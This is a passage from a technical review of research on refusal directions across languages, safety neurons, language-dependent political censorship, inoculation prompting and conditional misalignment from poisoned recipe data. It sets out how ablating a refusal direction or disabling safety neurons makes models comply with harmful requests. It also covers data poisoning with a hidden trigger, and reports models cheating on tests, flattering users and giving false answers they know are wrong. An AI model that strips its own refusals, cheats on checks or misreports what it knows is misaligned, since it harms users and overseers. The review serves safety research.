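$R$ is the set of tokens that typically open a refusal in that language, such as "Sorry" in English, and $p_t$ is the probability that the answer starts with token $t$. A combined probability of 90% for these tokens gives a score of about 2.2, and 10% gives about −2.2. Wang and colleagues discarded candidate directions that changed the model's first-token predictions too much in general, then kept the one whose removal lowered the score most.

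Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the state that lies along it. With $\hat r$ as the direction scaled to length one,

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x)$$

For a state of (5, 10) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 11. Subtracting 11 times the direction from the state leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along the direction. Wang and colleagues did this subtraction at every layer and token. To strengthen refusal, they added a multiple of the direction at one layer.

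### Near-parallel directions in 14 languages

The test set had 572 harmful prompts, machine-translated into each language. Before any intervention, Gemma 2 9B complied with fewer than 8% of them in every language except Yoruba, where it complied with 57%. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2% in English, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues call languages with stable refusals safety-aligned, and Yoruba safety-misaligned.

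Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in every language and model tested. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction also raised compliance in the other languages, to nearly 90% or higher. Adding the English direction to Gemma cut compliance to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba it fell only from 58% to 28%. The directions from different languages were nearly parallel, and in Llama they were most similar around layer 12.

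If the direction is the same, something else must explain why models refuse less in some languages. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct groups outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Llama's score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for the four other languages they compared. Harmful prompts that got an answer lay between the two groups, and pushing them back towards the refused prompts made the model refuse nearly all of them. This fits the toy model of refusal described earlier, in which all languages share a link $g$ but the harm signal $d_L$ is weaker in some of them.

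Silhouette scores do not perfectly match refusal rates. Llama's score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), although the model complied with 83% of the Yoruba requests and under 4% of the German ones. The extraction may also overstate the similarity between languages, because Wang and colleagues first dropped harmful prompts with a negative refusal score. The directions therefore describe prompts that the model was already inclined to refuse.

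### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, so it is unclear whether its weaker results were typical. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B with three more low-resource languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with in each language after she removed a direction.

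| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik starts so high that it has little room to rise. Ivanova therefore divided each change by the room available:

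$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Removing the English direction closed 81% of the gap to full compliance in Bashkir, a rise of only about 10 points. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English and lowered compliance in Bashkir by 16 points, the opposite of what removing a refusal direction should do. The model refuses so few Bashkir requests that the difference between the two averages may mostly reflect the requests' subject and wording.

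Ivanova concludes that directions from Tajik and Bashkir, the two languages with the fewest refusals, do not reliably change refusal in any language. This fits Bashkir but is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, which closed 63% of the gap, while removing the Belarusian direction closed only 56% of the gap in Tajik. Results from tests in Tajik and Bashkir are fragile because the model originally refused only about 46 of the 572 requests in Tajik and about 69 in Bashkir.

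Similarity between refusal directions did not reliably predict their effects. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. Yet removing the English direction eliminated about four-fifths of the refusals in Bashkir. Layer depth may partly explain this, since the Bashkir direction came closest to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. Ivanova used a single model and checked the translations through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere.

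Adding the English direction also helped where refusals were rare, cutting compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that steering with English activations alone restored safe behaviour in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. It also reports that the method fails when a language's rate before steering is very low or very high, so a developer can predict the failures.

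### Prompts that barely reach the English direction

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the harmful-minus-harmless difference $r_L$ in each language and asked how much of the English difference it recovers:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_L}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}} = \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_L)\,\frac{\lVert r_L\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert}$$

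For literal translations, the retained share at layer 16 was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in half of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Its cosine similarity was 0.46, which implies that the Swahili difference was about 0.59 times as long as the English one. A retained share can therefore be low because the difference is shorter, as well as because it points in a different direction. In the other 11 combinations, the cosine similarity was at most 0.15, so the directions differed too.

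Unfamiliar cultural references don't explain the gap. Native speakers rewrote each literal translation to suit local usage. Within a language, the literal and rewritten versions gave almost the same difference vector, with similarities of 0.95 to 0.996.

Oppong and colleagues take their results as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm in these languages. But they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since they measured states without changing them. This matters because Ivanova also found near-zero similarity at one layer for Bashkir, yet the English direction still controlled most of the refusals. The tokenizer also breaks Amharic into many small fragments, which may distort the state at the last token.

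Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. They searched for the best layer and token and dropped prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse, while Oppong and colleagues used the last token of every prompt. The languages also differ, since German, Chinese and Thai have far more training text than Twi. Together, the experiments suggest that models have a refusal mechanism that works in many languages, but that harmful requests in low-resource languages often fail to trigger it.

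### Shared safety neurons

A direction describes the model's state but not which parts of the model produce it. Zhang and colleagues looked for those parts in the attention layers, counting each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. They disabled neurons and measured how much the output changed. In each layer, they took the 3% with the largest effect on the output for harmful prompts and excluded any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary prompts. The neurons that remained in both English and another language are the shared safety neurons, which make up less than 0.3% of the total.

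Disabling the shared neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests in languages other than English from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3 8B and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling the same number of random neurons changed the rates by less than half a percentage point. Disabling each language's full set of safety neurons raised the rate by 26 points in Qwen and 37 in Llama, averaged over all the languages tested, so the shared neurons account for roughly a third of the effect in Qwen and a sixth in Llama. Zhang and colleagues describe the damage from disabling the two sets as comparable, which these figures do not support.

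The follow-up study, *Who Bridges Safety?*, found larger effects when it disabled shared connections between neurons in neighbouring layers. On a similar test, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3 8B and from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama. Disabling all of the safety connections in Qwen, shared or not, raised the rate only to 82.7%. Because disabling only the shared connections in Qwen had a larger effect than disabling all of them, the size of these effects does not show how much of the mechanism the languages share.

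Zhang and colleagues also tried to strengthen refusals. They fine-tuned only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of Llama's weights, on 802 harmful prompts paired with refusals, in English and in translation. Llama's rate of harmful answers on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, fell from 31.5% to 2.2%. Training an equal number of random neurons on the same data lowered it to 13.1%, so most of the improvement came from the data, although the choice of neurons added to it.

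Refusals learned this way also carried over to languages outside the training data. When the researchers left Bengali out, the success rate of harmful Bengali requests still fell from roughly 70% to about 14%. With English data alone, the MultiJail rate fell to 11.0% in Llama but rose from 10.9% to 23.5% in Gemma 2 9B. These results qualify the earlier finding that refusals taught in English carry over poorly. Training in several languages may teach refusal that extends to new languages.

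### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Chat models play a helpful assistant by default, and refusal is part of that character. They can also play other characters, and a direction in the model's internal state separates the assistant from the others. Lu and colleagues (2026) found this direction in English and called it the assistant axis. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured it in 31 languages in Qwen3 32B.

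In each language, the model answered 50 questions on subjects such as friendship, leadership and economic reform. It answered them first without a system prompt, then in 30 roles, including an alien, a doctor and a prisoner. A judge model picked out the answers that stayed fully in character. The axis is the average default state minus the average role-playing state:

$$a_L = \bar{h}^{\,\text{default}}_L - \bar{h}^{\,\text{role}}_L$$

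Cosine similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743 over the 30 other languages, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. It tended to rise with a language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large collection of web text (rank correlation 0.77).

| Share of web pages | Average similarity to the English axis |
|---|---|
| Above 1% | 0.846 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.777 |
| Below 0.1% | 0.577 |

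Noise in the estimates could produce a pattern like this, so Yoo and colleagues extracted some axes twice. Two extractions of the English axis had a similarity of 0.969, and two of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886. If the errors in the two languages are independent, they multiply the similarity between the English and Swahili axes by about $\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886} = 0.93$. Correcting for this raises that similarity only from 0.38 to 0.41.

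Another possible cause is that the judge accepted only 38% of role-playing answers in low-resource languages, compared with 82% in high-resource ones. However, the correlation did not change when Yoo and colleagues included the answers the judge had rejected. The number of tokens per character explained part of the pattern, but web share still predicted similarity after they controlled for tokens per character. The trend also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B. None of these checks covers translation quality. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts, and no native speakers reviewed them.

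The axis was also shorter in low-resource languages, so the assistant and the other characters were less distinct. The model's default state also lay further from the assistant end of the English axis. Lu and colleagues had proposed a safeguard that pushes the state back whenever it drops below a threshold on this axis. In all 30 other languages, the average default state falls below a threshold set in English, so the safeguard would often intervene when nothing was wrong.

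The behavioural difference was much smaller than the geometric one. Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests in nine languages with a prompt telling the model to play an amoral character, then moved the model's internal state along either the English axis or the language's own. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of the requests. A strong push towards the assistant cut this to 22.9%, and the two axes worked about equally well. Pushing away from the assistant along the language's own axis produced 2.1 points more harmful help than pushing along the English one.

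The gap of 2.1 points is small but noticeable, because steering in this direction had little effect overall. A push of −0.50 raised the rate by only 6.6 points. Still, the results agree with Ivanova's in one respect: a direction measured in English can control behaviour in languages whose own direction is quite different.

Fine-tuning on a personality trait gives a more direct test of transfer. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on English dialogues written in the style of a person with a particular trait, such as high extraversion. They subtracted the original weights from the new ones and added the difference, scaled up by 40%, to versions of Llama that other developers had adapted to Korean and Chinese. On a personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, extraversion rose from 3.15 to 4.44 in the Korean model and from 2.25 to 3.75 in the Chinese one.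 The same method for *low* extraversion lowered the scores by only 0.15 and 0.12. A trait learned from English text can therefore transfer to other languages, but these results do not show whether it would transfer to a language as distant as Swahili. The uneven persona axes might help explain why misalignment spread unevenly in Tiny Aya, although nobody has compared the two in one model.

### The Chinese exception

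The Chinese assistant axis had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language, although Chinese's large share of web text would predict a closer match. Its average similarity to the other 29 non-English axes was 0.51, while those 29 averaged 0.79 with one another. The Chinese axis was nevertheless the longest of all 31, and the model's default state in Chinese lay closer to the English assistant end than in any other non-English language. Qwen3's assistant persona is thus very distinct from its other personas in Chinese, but along a different direction than in other languages.

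Yoo and colleagues suggest that political training is responsible. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is Chinese, and Yoo and colleagues cite Casademunt and colleagues (2026), who found that Qwen3 models refuse or give false answers to sensitive political questions in Chinese while retaining the correct information. Training a model to follow such rules might change its persona more broadly, as narrow training on insecure code does. Their direct evidence is thin. They looked for the words most associated with each end of the Chinese axis and found "adherence" near the assistant end, but a word for "erotic" ranked above it.

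Qwen3's training may also have included far more Chinese text, or more Chinese conversations in its later stages, than the share of Chinese text on the web implies. If the Chinese axis also differs from the other languages' axes in models from other developers, such as Gemma and Llama, Alibaba's political training cannot be the main reason.

### Political questions in Chinese and English

Some models answer political questions differently depending on the language. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer in Chinese. GLM-Z1, from a Chinese developer, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including those about the Tiananmen protests. In Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Qwen seldom refused in Chinese, but 94% of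 its answers used official framing, as did 78% of DeepSeek's.

GLM-Z1's refusals are a bound trait, with Chinese as the feature. The model gives the facts in English, so the refusals cannot come from missing knowledge. They are also unlikely to come from pretraining text, because news articles and web pages seldom show an assistant declining to answer. Training on Chinese questions paired with refusals, with or without English contrast data, would explain the pattern, but the training data are not public.

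According to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Chinese models refused even the mildest factual question about Tiananmen, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as questions became more provocative. Refusing a topic however mild the question also looks more like deliberate training than general caution. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared models from Chinese and other developers on 145 political questions. All of them refused more often in Chinese, but the developer's country made a bigger difference than the language. The gap between the two groups was smaller on less sensitive questions.

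Counting only refusals can miss much of the effect of language. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that four Chinese models deflected the user, for example towards official channels, in 23% of answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

The tone of the answers follows a different pattern. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) put the same questions about tensions between the United States and China to models from both countries. All 11 took a more pro-Chinese position in Mandarin than in English. To check whether any language other than English would have this effect, the researchers also asked in Portuguese, where the average shift was only a seventh as large. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. State-aligned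 framing appeared in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones, and the shift was similar whoever had developed the model. Refusals were slightly rarer in Chinese than in English.

Chinese developers' fine-tuning does not easily explain a shift that also appears in American models. Pretraining text is a better explanation, which Waight, Yang and colleagues tested in *State media control influences large language models*. They first searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text. They compared five-word sequences in its Chinese documents with articles that the state had scripted or promoted, according to their project page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* About 1.64% of the documents matched, 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia.

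Waight and colleagues then trained an open model further on state-scripted articles. Fortune (2026) reports that the model called China an autocracy before this training and described it as democratic after 64,000 examples. Such text is enough to change a model's answers, even without examples of how to handle political questions. The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in the two languages. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The retraining experiment doesn't show how much of these gaps comes from state media, since other Chinese text and the companies' own fine-tuning in Chinese could contribute.

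*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences between languages when models judged disputes between pairs of countries, such as the United States and China, in English, Russian, French and Chinese. Perhaps choosing between two sides leaves less room for slant than answering freely, although *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* found a clear shift between languages in the positions models took.

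Fine-tuning is the more likely cause of refusals that are specific to the Chinese language and concentrated in Chinese developers' models, while pretraining text is the more likely cause of the milder slant found in models regardless of where they were developed. The official framing in Qwen's and DeepSeek's answers could come from either. Asking a model the same questions in both languages before and after its chat training would help distinguish the two causes, since any gap before chat training must come from pretraining.

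## Spanish in capital letters: two traits taught together

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their fine-tuning data, so outsiders can only infer why a model refuses in Chinese but answers in English. Researchers who write the training data can choose which traits occur together and then see which ones the model separates. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) took school mathematics problems in English and had GPT-4o rewrite the worked solutions in Spanish, entirely in capitals. A model trained on these solutions showed both traits, even on unrelated questions.

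Suppose a developer wants a model to answer in capital letters but not in Spanish. Filtering the data can't help, because every answer has both traits. Tan and colleagues put a system prompt requesting the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish", before every training example, and left it out when they tested the model. They call this inoculation prompting.

### One set of answers, three system prompts

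In the most detailed version of the experiment, Qwen2.5 7B was fine-tuned on about 2,000 Spanish answers in capital letters, under three conditions that differed only in the system prompt. The prompt was either a request for Spanish, a request for capitals, or the neutral "You are a helpful assistant." Each model was then tested with the neutral prompt, and again with "Be concise" added. The table shows how often each model displayed exactly one of the two traits.

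| System prompt in training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals | English in capitals, "Be concise" | Spanish without capitals, "Be concise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Requests Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Requests capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The model trained with the neutral prompt has low figures because it had learned both traits and usually showed them together. Requesting capitals in training worked almost perfectly, since the model then wrote ordinary Spanish. Requesting Spanish worked less well. Under the plain neutral prompt, 61% of that model's answers showed either both traits or neither. Answers with both would mean that the inoculation had failed, and answers with neither would mean that the capitals had also become tied to the training prompt. Adding two words to the test prompt doubled the rate of capitalized English,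 so the result depends heavily on the choice of neutral prompt.

After fine-tuning, the model wrote English in capitals, although the training data contained capitals only in the Spanish answers. All the training questions were in English, so the experiment can't show whether either trait depended on the language of the question.

GPT-4.1 gave similar results on 100 general chat prompts. It almost never answered in Spanish after training with the prompt that requested Spanish, but it also used capitals less than it did without inoculation. Tan and colleagues could not explain the drop in capitals.

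Counting answers reveals a trait only once it is strong enough to appear in them, so to follow the traits during training, Tan and colleagues wrote ten questions with one-word answers and tracked the log-probability of particular answers. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and −5 means a probability of about 0.7%. One question asked for the common word for H2O. The training data would favour "AGUA", so they measured "WATER", which has only the capitals, and "Agua", which has only the Spanish. In the model inoculated against Spanish, the log-probability of answers like "WATER" quickly rose to nearly 0, while that of answers like "Agua" soon levelled off. The pattern was reversed in the model inoculated against capitals.

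In a related experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were half Spanish and half French. Without inoculation, the model answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish half carried a prompt requesting Spanish and the French half had no system prompt, it answered in French. This result has a simpler explanation because the French half serves as contrast data, giving the model direct examples of how to answer when the prompt is absent. The capitalized Spanish data contain no such examples.

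### Why requesting a trait can prevent it

Fine-tuning changes a model most where the model predicts the training answers badly. For a capitalized Spanish answer, the loss splits into a part for the language and a part for the capitals:

$$-\log P(\text{Spanish, capitals}) = -\log P(\text{Spanish}) - \log P(\text{capitals} \mid \text{Spanish})$$

Suppose the model gives Spanish a probability of 1% without a prompt, so the first part of the loss is 4.6. If a prompt requesting Spanish raises the probability to 90%, that part falls to 0.1, and training does little to make the model more inclined to speak Spanish. The capitals are still as unexpected as before, so training continues to teach them. Tan and colleagues propose this mechanism in words, saying that inoculation makes the data less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's general behaviour.

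If the mechanism is right, a prompt's effect should depend on the behaviour it brings out, not its wording. To test this, researchers first trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then used those sentences as inoculation prompts for the capitalized Spanish data. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. "You are Alice" had the expected effect but was weaker than an explicit request for capitals, and the average log-probability of uncapitalized Spanish levelled off at around −5.

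One of their other results fits the mechanism badly. They trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers produced by another copy that had been told to love owls. The trained model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. A training prompt about hating owls prevented the increase, even though hating owls is the opposite of the trait, while a prompt about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more here than the instruction it appeared in.

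Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, turned the idea into a formula. Let $T^*$ be the level of a trait in the training answers, and $T_s$ the level the original model already shows when given the inoculation prompt. Training under that prompt should then change the trait under a neutral prompt by

$$\Delta T = k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

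The factor $k$ is the share of the change that carries over from the training prompt to the neutral one. With $T^* = 90$ and $k = 1$, a prompt that elicits a level of 80 before training leaves a general increase of 10, while one that elicits 20 leaves 70. Prompts that elicit a trait more strongly before training should therefore suppress it better after it. A developer can measure $T_s$ without training a model.

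Wichers and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing many prompts in each of four settings. The correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour before training and how much the behaviour was suppressed afterwards was 0.90 for a false link between restaurant ambiance and good reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 both for code that cheats on its tests and for agreeing with a user's wrong answer. The comparisons included neutral and irrelevant prompts, so some of the correlation reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts rather than differences among the relevant ones.

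The rule also has exceptions. Wichers and colleagues found that some prompts prevented cheating in a base model (one without instruction training) even though they had elicited no cheating beforehand. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made a prompt much less effective against agreement with wrong answers. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) compared 16 prompts for the same problem and found that elicitation only weakly predicted their effects. Placing the prompts after the user's message cut agreement by an average of 20.9 percentage points, but the models genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses in every condition.

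Inoculation can also block a trait that the developer wants to keep. When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief answers with a prompt asking for brevity, the model learned to be playful but not brief. When the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness blocked both traits. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the prompt had already produced much of the empathy training was meant to teach.

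### Irrelevant prompts can suppress traits too

An inoculation prompt tells the model to show a trait, but it is also a fixed sentence that the model can associate with whatever it learns. Riché and Warncke, who had both worked on the study by Tan and colleagues, argued that this association could weaken traits at test time even if the sentence was unrelated to those traits.

They tested this by replacing inoculation prompts with irrelevant ones, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with many paraphrases, usually thousands, so that the model had no fixed wording to associate with the behaviour. They repeated or adapted seven setups from the two original papers, mostly with small Qwen models. In the misalignment setups, the "wanted" trait was the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code, and the unwanted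 trait was misalignment on unrelated questions.

| Setup | Fixed irrelevant prompts | Paraphrased inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Weakened or removed some traits | Restored most of the wanted trait, with a small rise in the unwanted one |
| Spanish and capitals | Suppressed neither trait | Restored the wanted trait but also raised the unwanted one |
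| Bad medical advice | One prompt partly suppressed misalignment | Restored most of the narrow behaviour, with only slightly less misalignment than without inoculation |
| Insecure code | One prompt clearly suppressed misalignment | Removed the protection against misalignment |
| Cheating on stated criteria | Similar to insecure code | Removed most of the protection |
| Code that cheats on its tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
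| Persuasive but toxic replies | Reduced toxicity | Reduced toxicity, but less than fixed prompts on average |

Paraphrasing worked most clearly when the model was trained on answers in French and capitals, with French as the wanted trait and capitals as the unwanted one. After training with a single fixed request for capitals, the model used almost no French when tested without an added instruction. Training with paraphrases of that request restored the French, while capitals stayed rare. In most other setups, paraphrasing brought back the unwanted trait as well.

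One reason is that binding suppresses both traits, so if a model has tied Spanish and capitals to a particular sentence, removing that tie brings both back. Paraphrasing may also weaken the inoculation, either because some versions elicit the unwanted trait less strongly or because the model takes longer to connect the trait with a changing prompt. Riché and Warncke couldn't separate these explanations, so a trait's return after paraphrasing doesn't prove that binding had suppressed it.

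Even switching from one neutral prompt to another between training and testing reduced misalignment. Models trained on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt showed much less misalignment when tested with "You are a helpful assistant" than models trained and tested with "You are a helpful assistant". The table of results for Spanish and capitals has the same problem, because the model trained without inoculation was given the plain neutral prompt throughout training, whereas the inoculated models were first given it in the test.

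Some prompts had a different flaw. A prompt that asks for harmful medical advice describes everything the medical dataset teaches. If the model can already comply, the loss is low from the start and training changes the model very little. Misalignment then stays low, but so would any other trait in the data, and barely training the model could produce a similar result.

### Spanish and capitals as an exception

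In the Spanish and capitals setup, fixed irrelevant prompts did not suppress either trait. On general chat questions, they made both traits appear more often, which surprised Riché and Warncke. On new mathematics problems like those in training, the prompts made no difference because both traits were already close to their maximum.

Binding to any fixed prompt therefore cannot explain the original result. It also cannot explain why the same answers produced English in capitals after one prompt and Spanish in ordinary case after another, because binding regardless of the prompt's content should weaken both traits in each case. Which trait weakens must depend on what the prompt requests.

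Binding still seems to have played some part. In Riché and Warncke's replication, a fixed inoculation prompt suppressed the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one, and paraphrasing the prompt restored the wanted trait. Perhaps a writing habit is more easily tied to a sentence about how to write than to a fact about Venus. That would reconcile the two findings, but nobody has tested it. The replication also used only one training run for each data point.

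### Inoculation or binding

The formula from Wichers and colleagues can describe both effects. Inoculation raises $T_s$, so there is less of the trait left to learn. Binding lowers $k$, so less of what the model learns carries over to other prompts. Wichers and colleagues found $k$ close to 1, but they used training and test prompts that were almost the same, such as "Write a playful response" and "Write a response". This similarity made a large difference in Riché and Warncke's style pairs. When they dropped the neutral instruction at test time, which made the test less like training, both irrelevant and inoculation prompts suppressed the traits completely.

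The two effects multiply, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. Suppose a trait starts at 0 and reaches 90 after ordinary training, an inoculation prompt elicits 60 before training, and only 60% of what the model learns carries over to the neutral prompt.

| Effects present | Calculation | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 × (90 − 0) | 90 |
| Binding only | 0.6 × (90 − 0) | 54 |
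| Inoculation only | 1 × (90 − 60) | 30 |
| Both | 0.6 × (90 − 60) | 18 |

Inoculation lowers the trait by 36 points when added to binding and by 60 when added to ordinary training. An experimenter can still test whether a relevant prompt suppresses a trait more than an irrelevant one, and whether the wanted trait survives. Riché and Warncke conclude that binding explains part of the effect in at least some setups, but that the amount varies too much between setups to give a general figure.

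For emergent misalignment, the evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo prompt, worded much like an effective one but with no mention of flawed code, did not protect GPT-4.1. Riché and Warncke found one irrelevant prompt that did protect a Qwen model, while an inoculation prompt describing general misalignment failed. GPT-4.1 also continued to write insecure code after inoculation against general misalignment, so the inoculation looks selective. But binding could produce the same pattern, because the test coding questions resembled the training data and the misalignment questions did not. A partly bound model might first lose the behaviour tested by questions less like its training data.

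*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides better evidence that inoculation involves more than binding. In three models with 6.9 billion weights, strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that elicited the trait protected the models more than placebos did. Some of this protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the prompt had only hidden the misalignment, restoring the prompt should have brought all of the misalignment back.

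However, part of it does come back, and some inoculated traits also return when a test prompt merely resembles the one used in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts do this. Prompts that put the model in an internal state like the one produced by the training prompt are more likely to bring the behaviour back.

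Most of the evidence against a pure inoculation account comes from models with about seven billion weights. Tan and colleagues used three training runs per condition for GPT-4.1, but their most detailed measurements come from the small Qwen model, so it is uncertain whether a larger model would tie what it learns more or less strongly to its training prompt. Riché and Warncke also note that the traits in their pairs were often correlated.

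### Adding safe examples

The data in the original experiment include no examples of what the model should do without the inoculation prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues add a small set of such examples, which have the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. They call this method stratified inoculation prompting.

In the French and capitals setup, the model is meant to learn French without the capitals. Of the 5,000 training examples, 3,750 are French answers in capitals with the prompt "You write every response in ALL CAPS". The other 1,250 are ordinary French answers with varied prompts. Some of these prompts are neutral, some are unrelated facts about, for example, snow leopards, and some ask for lower case or tell the model to ignore a request for capitals. Only 250 of the ordinary French answers are distinct, and the rest are repeats.

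Across five setups with models of 7 to 32 billion weights, this preserved more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation did. Under prompts that didn't request the unwanted trait, it also reduced that trait to about the level seen in models trained only on safe examples. Giving all the safe examples the same neutral prompt was enough to restore much of the wanted trait, which supports the view that binding had suppressed it. Varied prompts suppressed the unwanted trait better. Repeating the same safe examples also helped suppress it but did not reliably strengthen the wanted trait, which required more distinct examples.

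In practice a developer has to sort the data with an imperfect classifier. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that putting an inoculation prompt on a safe example did little harm, but leaving it off an example with the unwanted trait taught the model to show that trait under ordinary prompts. They therefore recommend inoculating every doubtful example. After training, the exact inoculation prompt still triggers the unwanted trait.

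### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, remove the training prompt altogether. They first train a LoRA adapter on data with only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it and train a second adapter on the data with both traits, so that each adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0 v + B_u A_u v + BAv$$

The frozen pair $B_u A_u$ supplies the unwanted trait, as the inoculation prompt did, so the new pair $BA$ has less of it to learn. The researchers delete $B_u A_u$ before using the model. Users cannot restore it with a prompt, so anything the model has tied to it should stay inactive.

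This method also works for traits that a prompt cannot elicit. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on 50,000 French answers written in a cipher that it could not use on request. The training answers contained no ordinary French words. An inoculation prompt did not stop the model from learning the cipher, but when it was trained with a frozen adapter for the cipher, it learned to answer in plain French and did not reliably learn the cipher.

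Control adapters further supported both mechanisms. A frozen adapter filled with random numbers made almost no difference to what the model learned. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait somewhat weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues suggest this may be because the traits became tied to the adapter's presence. An adapter carrying the unwanted trait suppressed that trait much more than the unrelated adapter did. It also lowered the loss at the start of training in most setups, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

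Across nine setups, the basic adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but preserved less of the wanted one than inoculation prompts did. Versions that learn when to weaken the frozen adapter kept more of the wanted trait, but they suppressed the unwanted one less, and more prompts unexpectedly brought it back. The confidence intervals are too wide to say how much better any of these versions is than a well-chosen prompt.

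## Behaviour tied to incidental cues in the training data

An inoculation prompt is a cue that the developer adds on purpose, but most cues get into training data by accident. A set of bad examples has a subject, a layout and a dialect, and a model can learn to associate the bad behaviour with any of them. Dubiński and colleagues call the result conditional misalignment, misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data.

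### Poisonous fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues used language models to write thousands of recipes for a dataset with a cue that ordinary safety tests would miss. Every fish or seafood dish contained something dangerous, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, and every other dish was safe. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisoned recipes.

They then asked the eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues had used to measure emergent misalignment, plus a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. None of the questions is a request for a recipe. The table shows results for three of them from GPT-4o trained on 20% poisoned recipes.

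| Question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
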